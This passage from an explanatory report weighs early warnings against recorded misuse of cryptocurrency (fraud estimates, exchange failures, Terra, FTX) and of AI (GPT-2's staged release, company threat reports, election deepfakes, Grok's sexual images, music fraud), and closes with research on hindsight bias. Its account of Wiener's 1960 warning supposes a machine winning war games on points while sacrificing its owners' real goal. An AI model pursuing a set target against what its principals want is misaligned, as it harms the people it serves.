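The alert proved correct as a warning to later investors, more clearly than most predictions about cryptocurrency have. Trozze and colleagues reviewed 116 publications and found 47 types of cryptocurrency fraud, of which Ponzi schemes and similar "high-yield" programmes came up most often. That ranking reflects what researchers and officials wrote about, not how often each fraud happened.

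### The letter to Congress

On 1 June 2022, 26 computer scientists and software engineers sent Congress the *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (2022). They included the security expert Bruce Schneier and the software engineer Molly White. About 1,700 people had signed by the time the campaign closed, according to Diehl's *Congressional Letter Campaign*. The signers warned of money laundering, ransomware, large-scale scams and sudden runs on cryptocurrencies. They also made the stronger claims that the technology could never reverse a fraudulent payment and that it was poorly suited to almost every purpose its promoters proposed.

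The cryptographer Matthew Green agreed that the field was full of scams and needed regulation, but rejected the stronger claims (*In defense of cryptocurrency*, 2022). He disclosed that he had designed private cryptocurrencies and was working on a related start-up. Green argued that the currency's rules, not the ledger, determine whether a payment can be reversed. A bank that writes in ink can still refund a customer by making a new entry. Similarly, the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar) could already freeze a thief's tokens and create new ones for the victim.

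Green's argument was stronger, though freezing tokens is a limited remedy. The issuer doesn't have to help, and a freeze achieves little once the thief has exchanged the tokens for something else. In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to be able to freeze tokens when a court or agency lawfully orders it, but nobody has that power over bitcoin itself.

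The signers' complaint about energy use also proved more valid for some currencies than others. Green accepted that mining wasted enormous amounts of electricity but expected other currencies to stop relying on it. Ethereum stopped mining in September 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%, while Bitcoin still uses mining.

Schneier, in *On the Dangers of Cryptocurrencies and the Uselessness of Blockchain*, accepted Green's technical points but thought they missed the main issue. Schneier asked for one problem, other than collecting ransomware payments, that only a blockchain could solve. Ransomware was excluded because criminals could not easily collect ransoms through banks or in cash. A payment system in which nobody can refuse a transfer is especially useful to people whom a bank would refuse. Some of them are criminals, but others are dissidents or live in countries with failing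 banks.

Schneier's challenge about usefulness is harder to test than Dillinger's prediction about the price was. A defender can point to someone in a country with high inflation who saves in dollar stablecoins, and Schneier can reply that a company could offer the same service with an ordinary database. To settle this, they would first have to agree on whether avoiding the local banks and government is part of the service.

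### Failed exchanges and scams

Early critics overlooked the risk that exchanges would fail, which was one of the first risks that researchers measured. Moore and Christin's *Beware the middleman* (2013) tracked 40 bitcoin exchanges that had opened over the previous three years and found that 18 had closed, often wiping out their customers' balances. Six of the 18 said they had repaid customers, five had not, and there was too little evidence to tell for the other seven. The median exchange lasted 381 days, according to CoinDesk's *45 percent of bitcoin exchanges fail study finds*.

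Larger exchanges were less likely to close but more likely to suffer a security breach. D Magazine quotes an estimate that an exchange handling 275 bitcoin a day had a 20% chance of a breach, while one handling 5,570 had a 70% chance.

Closures remained common as the industry grew. By March 2015, 38 of 80 exchanges had closed and 26 had suffered at least one breach. Mukherjee and Moore found in *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* that 40% of 822 exchanges operating between 2010 and 2022 had shut down. A closure isn't necessarily a fraud, since many small businesses fail honestly. Ordinary securities exchanges also face cyber attacks. More than half of 46 surveyed had experienced one, according to Fortune's *Risk of Bitcoin hacking is real* (2016), though that figure counts attacks whether or not customers lost anything.

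It can also be impossible to tell whether outsiders or owners took the money. In 2011 MyBitcoin, a site that stored people's coins, said it had been hacked and offered customers 49% of their holdings. Vice's *If Your Bitcoins Are Stolen in a Major Hack* (2011) reports that some customers suspected the owners had staged the theft, and that at least one complained to the FBI. In either case the ledger would show coins moving from the site's addresses to addresses with unknown owners.

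Vasek and Moore (2015), in *There's No Free Lunch, Even Using Bitcoin*, studied operations that had been fraudulent from the start. They used lists from volunteers and online forums to identify 192 scams, including Ponzi schemes, fake exchanges and wallets set up to steal whatever users put in. They found bitcoin addresses for only 21% of the scams. That group had taken at least $11 million from about 13,000 victims, and the most successful scams depended on large payments from very few people. The total is a minimum because Vasek and Moore could not trace payments to the other 79% on the ledger.

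Even for a known scam, the amount lost depends on how one counts. Investors put at least 700,000 bitcoin into Shavers's scheme, but he paid back 507,148 as withdrawals and supposed interest. The 700,000 bitcoin were worth $4.5 million at average prices during the scheme and more than $60 million on the day the SEC brought charges. A researcher could honestly report either dollar figure, or only the part that investors never got back.

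### How much of the activity is criminal?

Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, Drugs, and Bitcoin*, produced the best-known high estimate of illegal bitcoin use. They began with users whom they could link to crime through police seizures, online drug markets and forums. They then looked for other users who traded mostly with this group or behaved in similar ways. They concluded that about a quarter of bitcoin users were involved in illegal activity, and that these users accounted for 46% of transactions and 23% of transaction value between 2009 and April 2017.

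Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, criticised the use of raw ledger volume because they found that about 90% of it was not economically meaningful. It came from people moving coins between their own addresses or receiving change. After removing these transfers, they attributed most of the remaining volume to exchanges and other trading, and less than 3% to illegal transactions, scams and gambling combined.

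Chainalysis, a company that sells tracing software to police forces and banks, publishes a yearly estimate of illicit transactions across all the cryptocurrencies it covers. In early 2025 it reported that known illicit addresses had received $40.9 billion in 2024, or 0.14% of all transaction volume.

| Estimate | What counts as criminal | Divided by | Illicit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues, 2009–2017 | Activity of users inferred to be involved in crime | Bitcoin transactions | 46% by number, 23% by value |
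| Makarov and Schoar, from 2015 | Payments tied to known illegal services, scams and gambling | Bitcoin volume between separate parties | Under 3% |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | Payments to known illicit addresses | Volume across many cryptocurrencies | 0.14% |

These figures differ so much partly because they cover different years and currencies. Foley and colleagues found that the illicit share fell as bitcoin attracted more mainstream interest. They also inferred unreported crimes, so they may have counted some innocent users, while the other two estimates leave out unidentified criminals.

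The denominator matters just as much. Suppose, using invented figures, that criminals receive $50 billion in a year when the ledger records $10 trillion of transfers. The illicit share is 0.5%. If $9 trillion of those transfers were traders moving money between exchanges, excluding them raises the share to 5%. An exchange deciding how many transfers to investigate needs the first percentage, while a legislator who wants to know what people use cryptocurrency for, apart from trading it, needs the second.

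Estimates of illicit payments also change after publication. Chainalysis first reported $24.2 billion for 2023, then raised this to $46.1 billion a year later because it had identified more illicit addresses. A newly published figure is therefore likely to be too low, and comparing it with an older, revised one can make crime appear to fall. For 2025 the company reported at least $154 billion, still less than 1% of transaction volume. Most of the increase came from organisations under sanctions, particularly Russian ones. Evading sanctions is a crime, but the increase is weak evidence of whether ordinary users were more or less safe than the year before.

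Victims' reports give a more direct measure of fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received almost 150,000 complaints involving cryptocurrency for 2024. The reported losses came to $9.3 billion, which was 66% more than in 2023 and more than half of all losses reported to the centre. Many victims never report a fraud, and some may misjudge what they lost. Without cryptocurrency, some swindlers might have asked for bank transfers instead, but banks can sometimes stop or recall those, so it is unlikely that all of the money would have been lost anyway.

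### Terra and FTX

Promoters and insiders were mainly responsible for the two biggest cryptocurrency failures of 2022. Terra was a blockchain with a stablecoin, TerraUSD, that was not backed by dollars in a bank. Instead, holders could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second token, Luna. This worked as long as people wanted Luna. In May 2022, so many holders tried to swap out of TerraUSD that the system created vast quantities of Luna. Luna's price collapsed, and about $40 billion of market value disappeared within days.

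TerraUSD's bad design could have failed without anyone lying, but its co-founder, Do Kwon, also committed fraud by misleading investors. The price had slipped below a dollar in 2021, a year before the collapse, and Kwon said that the system had repaired itself. Anyone could see the price recover, but the public did not know that a trading firm had secretly agreed to buy TerraUSD to push it back up. Kwon pleaded guilty in August 2025 and received a 15-year prison sentence that December.

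FTX was one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges until it collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had let Alameda Research, a trading firm under the same ownership, spend billions of dollars of customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The fraud relied on FTX's own accounting software, which allowed Alameda's balance to fall below zero. A dishonest stockbroker could do the same with shares. Independent audits and separate accounts for customers' money might have prevented the fraud, but reversible payments would not have.

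The signers of the letter to Congress deserve little credit for predicting Terra's collapse, which happened a few weeks before they wrote. Their warning about large scams fits FTX, but they did not describe an exchange spending its customers' deposits. Moore and Christin came closer nine years earlier by showing how often customers lost their balances when an exchange closed. However, they also found that busy exchanges were less likely to close, which would have made FTX look fairly safe.

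Outsiders also stole more than $400 million from FTX's wallets on the night it filed for bankruptcy, and people following the ledger saw the coins leave within hours. The much larger fraud by insiders had gone on for years without anyone detecting it from the ledger. It came to light after a journalist published details of Alameda's balance sheet and customers rushed to withdraw their money. Chainalysis left FTX out of its illicit total for 2022 until the jury reached its verdict, then added the $8.7 billion that creditors claimed.

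## Artificial intelligence: early warnings and records of actual misuse

Unlike blockchain records, which anyone can search, conversations with an AI chatbot usually stay on the servers of the company that runs it. Most of what outsiders know about AI misuse therefore comes from the companies that sell AI. The warnings are easier to study, because researchers began publishing them long before there was much AI to misuse.

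### Wiener and Weizenbaum

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that a machine might achieve the goal its owners had set while ruining what they really wanted. For example, a machine that had learned to win war games on points might sacrifice the country's survival to win that way. Nobody intends that harm, so Wiener was warning about accidents. An AI agent's own misbehaviour is also not misuse, because no person intends the harm.

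Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became famous with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. According to TIME's *Science* column, "hardheaded businessmen" were soon listening to him. Many of them agreed with his prediction that automation was coming, but that did not mean they heeded his warning about it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was disturbed to find people confiding in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some decisions need human wisdom and should not be left to computers. He also suggested that governments would monitor phone calls with machines that understood speech. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, reviewed the book under the title "An Unreasonable Book".

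Weizenbaum's suggestion about surveillance was a fairly specific warning of misuse. Fifty years later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described people using Claude, the company's AI model, to build systems that identify and monitor dissidents. These systems serve the purpose Weizenbaum feared, although the technology is different.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs on many subjects, but released only the smallest of its four versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the decision, lists the misuses the company feared, including fake news articles, emails impersonating other people and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released the larger versions in stages, hoping to give researchers time to reduce the risks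 and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read.

Many researchers thought OpenAI's staged release of its language model was ridiculous. Yoav Goldberg, who studies language processing, joked on Twitter that his laboratory had made an amazing breakthrough but would publish only its ordinary papers, in case the discovery fell into the wrong hands. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also staged the release of a model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and that somebody had to create them.

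OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2 in May and the third in August. It said in August that malicious use of the third version could change its plan to publish the largest, which it released that November. By then, according to Synced (2019), OpenAI had learned that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that the model could be adapted for misuse and that its output was hard to detect, but it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), but had found no case of anyone doing it. The company added that it could not be aware of every threat.

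This finding is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it looks. OpenAI published it on the day the largest version of GPT-2 was released, so the finding covered nine months in which the public had only the smaller versions. The years since are a better test, because anyone has been able to download the full model. No well-known fraud or propaganda campaign has depended on it, so the warning was probably a false alarm about GPT-2 itself.

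OpenAI also predicted that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent. This prediction has held up much better, since criminals and propagandists now use later models for all the purposes OpenAI listed. The people who mocked the company were mostly right about that model, but they could infer little from it about later ones.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) treats the staged release as an attempt to gain time. It recommends that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because outside testers who depend on the developer may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. In 2020, OpenAI instead kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet, so staff could watch for misuse and block users. This arrangement is also how AI companies came to hold most of the evidence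 about misuse.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, questioned the race to build ever-larger language models. It argued that training them used a lot of energy, that they picked up prejudices from text too vast for anyone to check, and that readers would mistake their fluent writing for understanding. It also warned that extremists could misuse the models to generate large amounts of plausible text to attract recruits, but most of its warnings concerned harm from ordinary use.

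Gebru was one of the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, before the paper came out, Google asked her to withdraw it, according to Fortune (2020). Gebru offered to take her name off if the company explained who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after a transition period. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that he had accepted her resignation, but Gebru told VentureBeat that she had never offered one.

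They also disagreed about the reason. Dean said the paper had ignored recent research, according to VentureBeat, while Gebru said Google was retaliating for an email she had sent colleagues criticising its managers. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. MIT Technology Review (2020) described her exit as the culmination of the conflict over the paper. Both the paper and the email may have contributed to her exit, since she sent the email during the dispute. Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru and signed the paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell", also lost her job, as Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* notes.

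The dispute made the paper famous, so if Google wanted to keep the criticism quiet, it failed. Tech Brew (2023) recalled the paper two years later, after Google's new chatbot Bard made a mistake in a promotional video and the company's shares lost $100 billion in value in a day. Bard's confident error fits the paper's point about fluency and understanding, but it isn't evidence of whether extremists would use chatbots to find recruits.

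### What AI companies report

OpenAI has published reports on malicious uses of its models since early 2024, and Anthropic since March 2025. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company finds suspicious accounts through automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. Investigators then review the activity on those accounts, identify who is responsible if they can, and ban the accounts.

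Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. A group it links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals it suspects of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole customer data from companies and threatened to publish it. Other users ran a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic argues that small groups and even individuals can now carry out attacks that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

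Some of the cases were only attempts. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which someone asked for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more harmful. Anthropic's systems refused. The request alone is weak evidence that a weapon would have followed.

The cases also can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to a proper count. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to classify. Of these users, 69% had asked Claude for help developing attack tools, and 6.5% had used it to move through a network they had already broken into.

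Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model had contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and in principle it could explain all of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts are active in each half of the year. If the company catches 30% of each group in the first half, a third of its cases are higher-risk. If it then catches 75% of the higher-risk accounts but still 30% of the others, the share rises to 56% even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

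Fraudsters have mostly used AI to carry out old swindles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia, with staff writing some of the messages and a chatbot writing others. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports on another Cambodian network that combined romance fraud with fake investments and bogus police officers. As Hammocks and colleagues would expect, these are familiar crimes committed by a new method.

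### How the seller's records can mislead

An AI company's records can make misuse look rarer than it is. Each company sees only its own customers, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use several models in one operation. Some developers also let people download their models and run them privately, where no company is monitoring them. Offenders who are careful, or who split their requests into small, innocent-looking parts, may go unnoticed.

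The same records can also make misuse look worse than it is. A company that hires more investigators will find more cases, as the American postal inspectors would have with more staff. It may also benefit from frightening stories, because people may assume that a model spies want to use is powerful. Anthropic published its September report while preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over AI safety. These circumstances gave the company reasons to publicise its vigilance, though they don't make the cases untrue.

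It is also hard to decide what to count as misuse. The largest figures in Anthropic's report concern Chinese competitors that used fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. The report attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. Anthropic classes this as misuse, but the harm it describes falls mainly on Anthropic itself. Adding these exchanges to the hacking and fraud cases would produce a total that mostly reflected a commercial dispute.

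Even an absence of recorded cases can have several explanations. Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one instance of copying. It credits strong safeguards, at least for the lack of hacking. But fewer people had access to some of these models, and offenders may have preferred weaker, less closely guarded ones. Some may also have avoided detection.

OpenAI has also compared harmful with beneficial use, estimating in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as to commit them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reported the estimate. The comparison is reasonable, but the two uses are not equal, because one scammer's request may produce a text that goes to thousands of people, while checking a message protects a few at most. The estimate also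 leaves out scammers whom OpenAI did not recognise.

### Incident databases and police figures

Incident databases draw on public reports, not company files. Anyone can submit a news story to the AI Incident Database, and editors group stories about the same event. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses this database, counted 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. These totals include accidents and harm from ordinary use as well as misuse. They also depend on what journalists find interesting, so the first faked voice in a local election is more likely to be counted than yet another AI-written scam email.

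Police reports come from victims, so they are independent of journalists and AI companies. In early 2024, for example, Hong Kong police announced that an employee of a multinational company had paid about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. The company, the engineering firm Arup, later confirmed that fraudsters had faked the images and voices.

Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose by a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion, and reached about $20.9 billion in 2025. For 2025 the FBI also counted more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, or 4% of the total. The true share could be far higher, because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote a message. It could also be lower, if some people mistook an ordinary impostor for AI or if the fraud would have worked without it.

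The rise in total losses is no better a measure. Britain's banks reported £1.17 billion stolen through fraud in 2024, about the same as in 2023, although British criminals had access to the same chatbots as American ones. The two countries count different frauds, so the comparison is rough, but it is evidence against the idea that AI by itself drives up losses wherever it is available.

### The elections of 2024

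About half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) to disrupt them. In January, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

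That case was less typical than it seemed. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of election deepfakes and found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that people could have made the deceptive material cheaply without AI, as political campaigns have long done with misleading captions and edited clips.

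The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, reached a similar conclusion in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024). It found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined, but no evidence that they had changed a result.

These studies are good evidence against the prediction that a flood of deepfakes would decide elections. They are weaker evidence that deepfakes had no effect, because researchers can't see most private messages and rarely know why people vote as they do. Precautions may also have helped, so the prediction can't be called a pure false alarm. In February 2024, 20 technology companies promised to detect and label deceptive AI material about elections, but most of the promised measures were modest and seem unlikely to have prevented a flood of deepfakes.

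OpenAI's later reports mostly describe propaganda that few people saw. One network that OpenAI examined again in 2025 had 172 followers on X, and none of its posts there got more than four reposts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The company found no sign that they had reached a meaningful audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank whose audience also appears to have been small.

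An operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 was more successful. Russian operators had set up a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating the company had given to an operation it disrupted. But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they had reason to exaggerate their success, and OpenAI usually did not see them create campaign material with it. The case is therefore stronger evidence that covert propaganda can work than that AI makes it effective.

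### Sexual deepfakes and the EU ban

In *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography made without the subject's consent. Public debate concentrated on elections, but this early warning, based on harm already under way, proved a much better guide to later misuse than the predictions about elections.

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image. Euronews (2026) reports that people have downloaded deepfake pornography apps more than 705 million times, and that women were the victims in 99% of recent incidents. Downloads are a poor measure of harm, because people may install several apps without using them, and a single user may target a whole school class.

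In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained a picture-editing feature. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, users immediately began making and sharing sexualised images of women and girls. Eunews reports that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexually explicit images, including some 20,000 of children. The group extrapolated these totals from a sample of the images posted on X. An image alone doesn't always show whether the person in it is real or agreed to it, so the estimate may include images that weren't misuse. Even if most weren't, the number of victims would have been very large.

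Unlike the apps, Grok was a general-purpose product, and the European Union wrote its ban to cover both. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell an AI system designed to produce such images, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent them. The ban also covers using a system for this purpose and extends to child sexual abuse material. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of an adequate safeguard. A provider can therefore break the law by failing to guard against misuse it did not intend.

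Legislators moved quickly by their usual standards. They agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, about four months after the Grok scandal, and it has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Enforcing the ban may be harder than passing it. Around the time of Parliament's vote in June, a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that officials had not yet settled how to divide enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. Makers of small apps can also change names or operate from abroad more easily than X can.

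### Music fraud

Streaming services pay royalties according to how often people play each track, so a fraudster can upload music and use automated accounts to play it. With generative AI, the fraudster can make thousands of tracks at almost no cost and spread the plays among them so that no single track becomes suspiciously popular.

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that these tracks account for 1–3% of streams, but that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If those figures applied in the same period, fraudulent plays of AI music would make up at most 0.9% to 2.6% of all streams. One could accurately say either that people use this technology overwhelmingly for fraud or that the fraud affects a small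 part of the business.

Wendel, who works for Deezer, concludes that most people who upload AI music do so to commit fraud, but the figures don't quite establish that, because 85% is a share of streams, not of uploaders. A few fraudsters with automated accounts could produce most of the streams while thousands of honest amateurs attract no listeners. Deezer also sells its tool for detecting AI music to other companies, so it benefits when they worry about the problem. But it has direct evidence of how people play the tracks, which an outside researcher would lack, and it says it withholds royalties from streams it identifies as fraudulent.

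### Software flaws

AI can help people find software flaws, which attackers can exploit and defenders can repair. More than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

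The steady percentage is reassuring in one way, because the share should have risen if AI had made it easy to turn any flaw into an attack. But 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, about twice as many as were exploited the year before.

These figures don't show whether the public is less safe. The flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and recording a flaw is usually the first step towards repairing it. Some attackers will take more than a few months to exploit a newly discovered flaw, so the share for 2026 may rise. A count of exploited flaws also doesn't show how many people were affected, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against a million home computers.

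### The American response

The United States has responded to AI warnings mainly through the president's powers. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice.

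Early access could let officials find a dangerous ability before criminals do, the kind of opportunity Collingridge thought people usually miss. It is less useful against romance fraud or fake nudes, because the necessary abilities are already widely available. A later administration could also easily change or abandon a system that depends on voluntary agreements and export controls.

Publishing AI-made intimate images of people without their consent is a well-documented misuse, and Congress has made it a crime. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers both real and AI-made images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

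There is still no general federal law on the most capable AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it passed.

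## Was it foreseeable? Forecasts checked against events, and experiments on hindsight

Experiments show that knowing a harm happened distorts people's judgment of whether it was foreseeable. Anyone who asks today whether criminals could have been expected to fake voices with AI or collect ransoms in bitcoin already knows that they did, and it now seems obvious that they would.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the classic hindsight experiments in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short passage about an unfamiliar episode, such as the struggle between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage. One group of 20 read only those facts. Four other groups of 20 also read how the struggle had ended, with a different ending for each group.

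| Outcome | Average estimate by people who did not know the ending | Average estimate by people who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Only one of the four outcomes could have happened, yet the estimates in the last column add up to 170%. Whichever ending people read, they thought the facts had pointed to it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had read an ending to answer as they would have without reading it. They still rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't read it did.

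People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their answers. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

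These findings have held up well. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who knew the outcome would rank above 73% of those who didn't. A meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues (2004) found a smaller average effect, about 0.4 standard deviations.

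Hindsight bias can change how people assign blame. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of a second group, who were told that a flood had happened, judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Jurors who hear what a technology company knew before a harm occurred are in a similar position to the second group, because they already know the outcome.

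So even an honest recollection is poor evidence that someone saw a misuse coming. Only forecasts written down beforehand can count.

Checking a written forecast can also show that it covered more than people remember. Foresight's *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention Mid-Term Review* (2009) looked back at a project that Foresight, the British government's forecasting programme, had completed in 2004. The reviewers contacted about 140 people, of whom 30% replied. Some said the project had missed a radical change in online crime, from hackers who wanted fame to thieves who tried to stay invisible. The review itself states that the project did not include stealth. But the project's 2004 summary, *Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention*, lists criminals who stay hidden and who use automation to profit from large numbers of small transactions. The critics were wrong that the project missed the idea, though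 they had a point about emphasis, because it takes up only a few lines in a long table.

### How to score a forecast

A vague forecast is easy to get right, so a fair score depends on whether the forecaster specified the harm, the mechanism, the time and the scale. "Criminals will exploit digital money" includes only a broad harm. "By 2020, gangs will lock hospitals' files and collect at least $1 billion a year in digital currency" includes all four, so it could turn out wrong in several ways.

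Long lists of predictions also make success too easy. *Project 2020 Scenarios for the Future of Cybercrime*, by the industry alliance ICSPA working with the European police agency Europol, lists 17 activities that might become more apparent by 2020. If each had only a 20% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.8^17, or about 98%, and on average three or four would. A reviewer who quotes only those can make the forecasters look very perceptive.

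Forecasters also deserve less credit for predicting a crime that was already common when they wrote. As with Finley's tornadoes, their forecasts should be compared with one that requires no skill, which for crime is usually that existing crimes will continue.

### Six forecasts

The oldest of the six forecasts came from the Foresight Crime Prevention Panel, which British ministers set up in April 1999 to consider developments up to 20 years ahead, according to Hansard (2002). Its members came from business, universities, the police, government and voluntary groups. The panel published its conclusions in *Turning the Corner* in December 2000. LinuxSecurity's *The year is 2020 and it's a digicrime nightmare scenario* summed up the panel's forecast by saying that the thief of 2020 would want your whole digital persona rather than your car stereo.

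The 2004 Foresight project involved more than 260 experts and produced three scenarios for 2018. In "Touch Me Not", citizens refuse to let governments and companies intrude on their privacy. In "Knowing It All", the state collects a lot of information about its citizens. In "Frog Boiler", people depend on electronic systems that nobody has made secure. More than 60 people then took part in two-day games, in which they imagined they were living in 2018 and discussed what they should have done differently around 2004. The organisers used this imagined hindsight to make people think about decisions they could still change.

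*Project 2020*, which began in 2012, also relied on storytelling. One of its main characters is Kinuko, a 23-year-old who sees shop recommendations through her contact lenses and worries that someone could interfere with her great-grandfather's home.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) reports on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017 and the research that followed it. Its 26 authors considered only technology that existed at least as a demonstration or was plausible within five years. They described general trends they expected, such as attacks becoming cheaper and reaching more people, and added short fictional scenarios.

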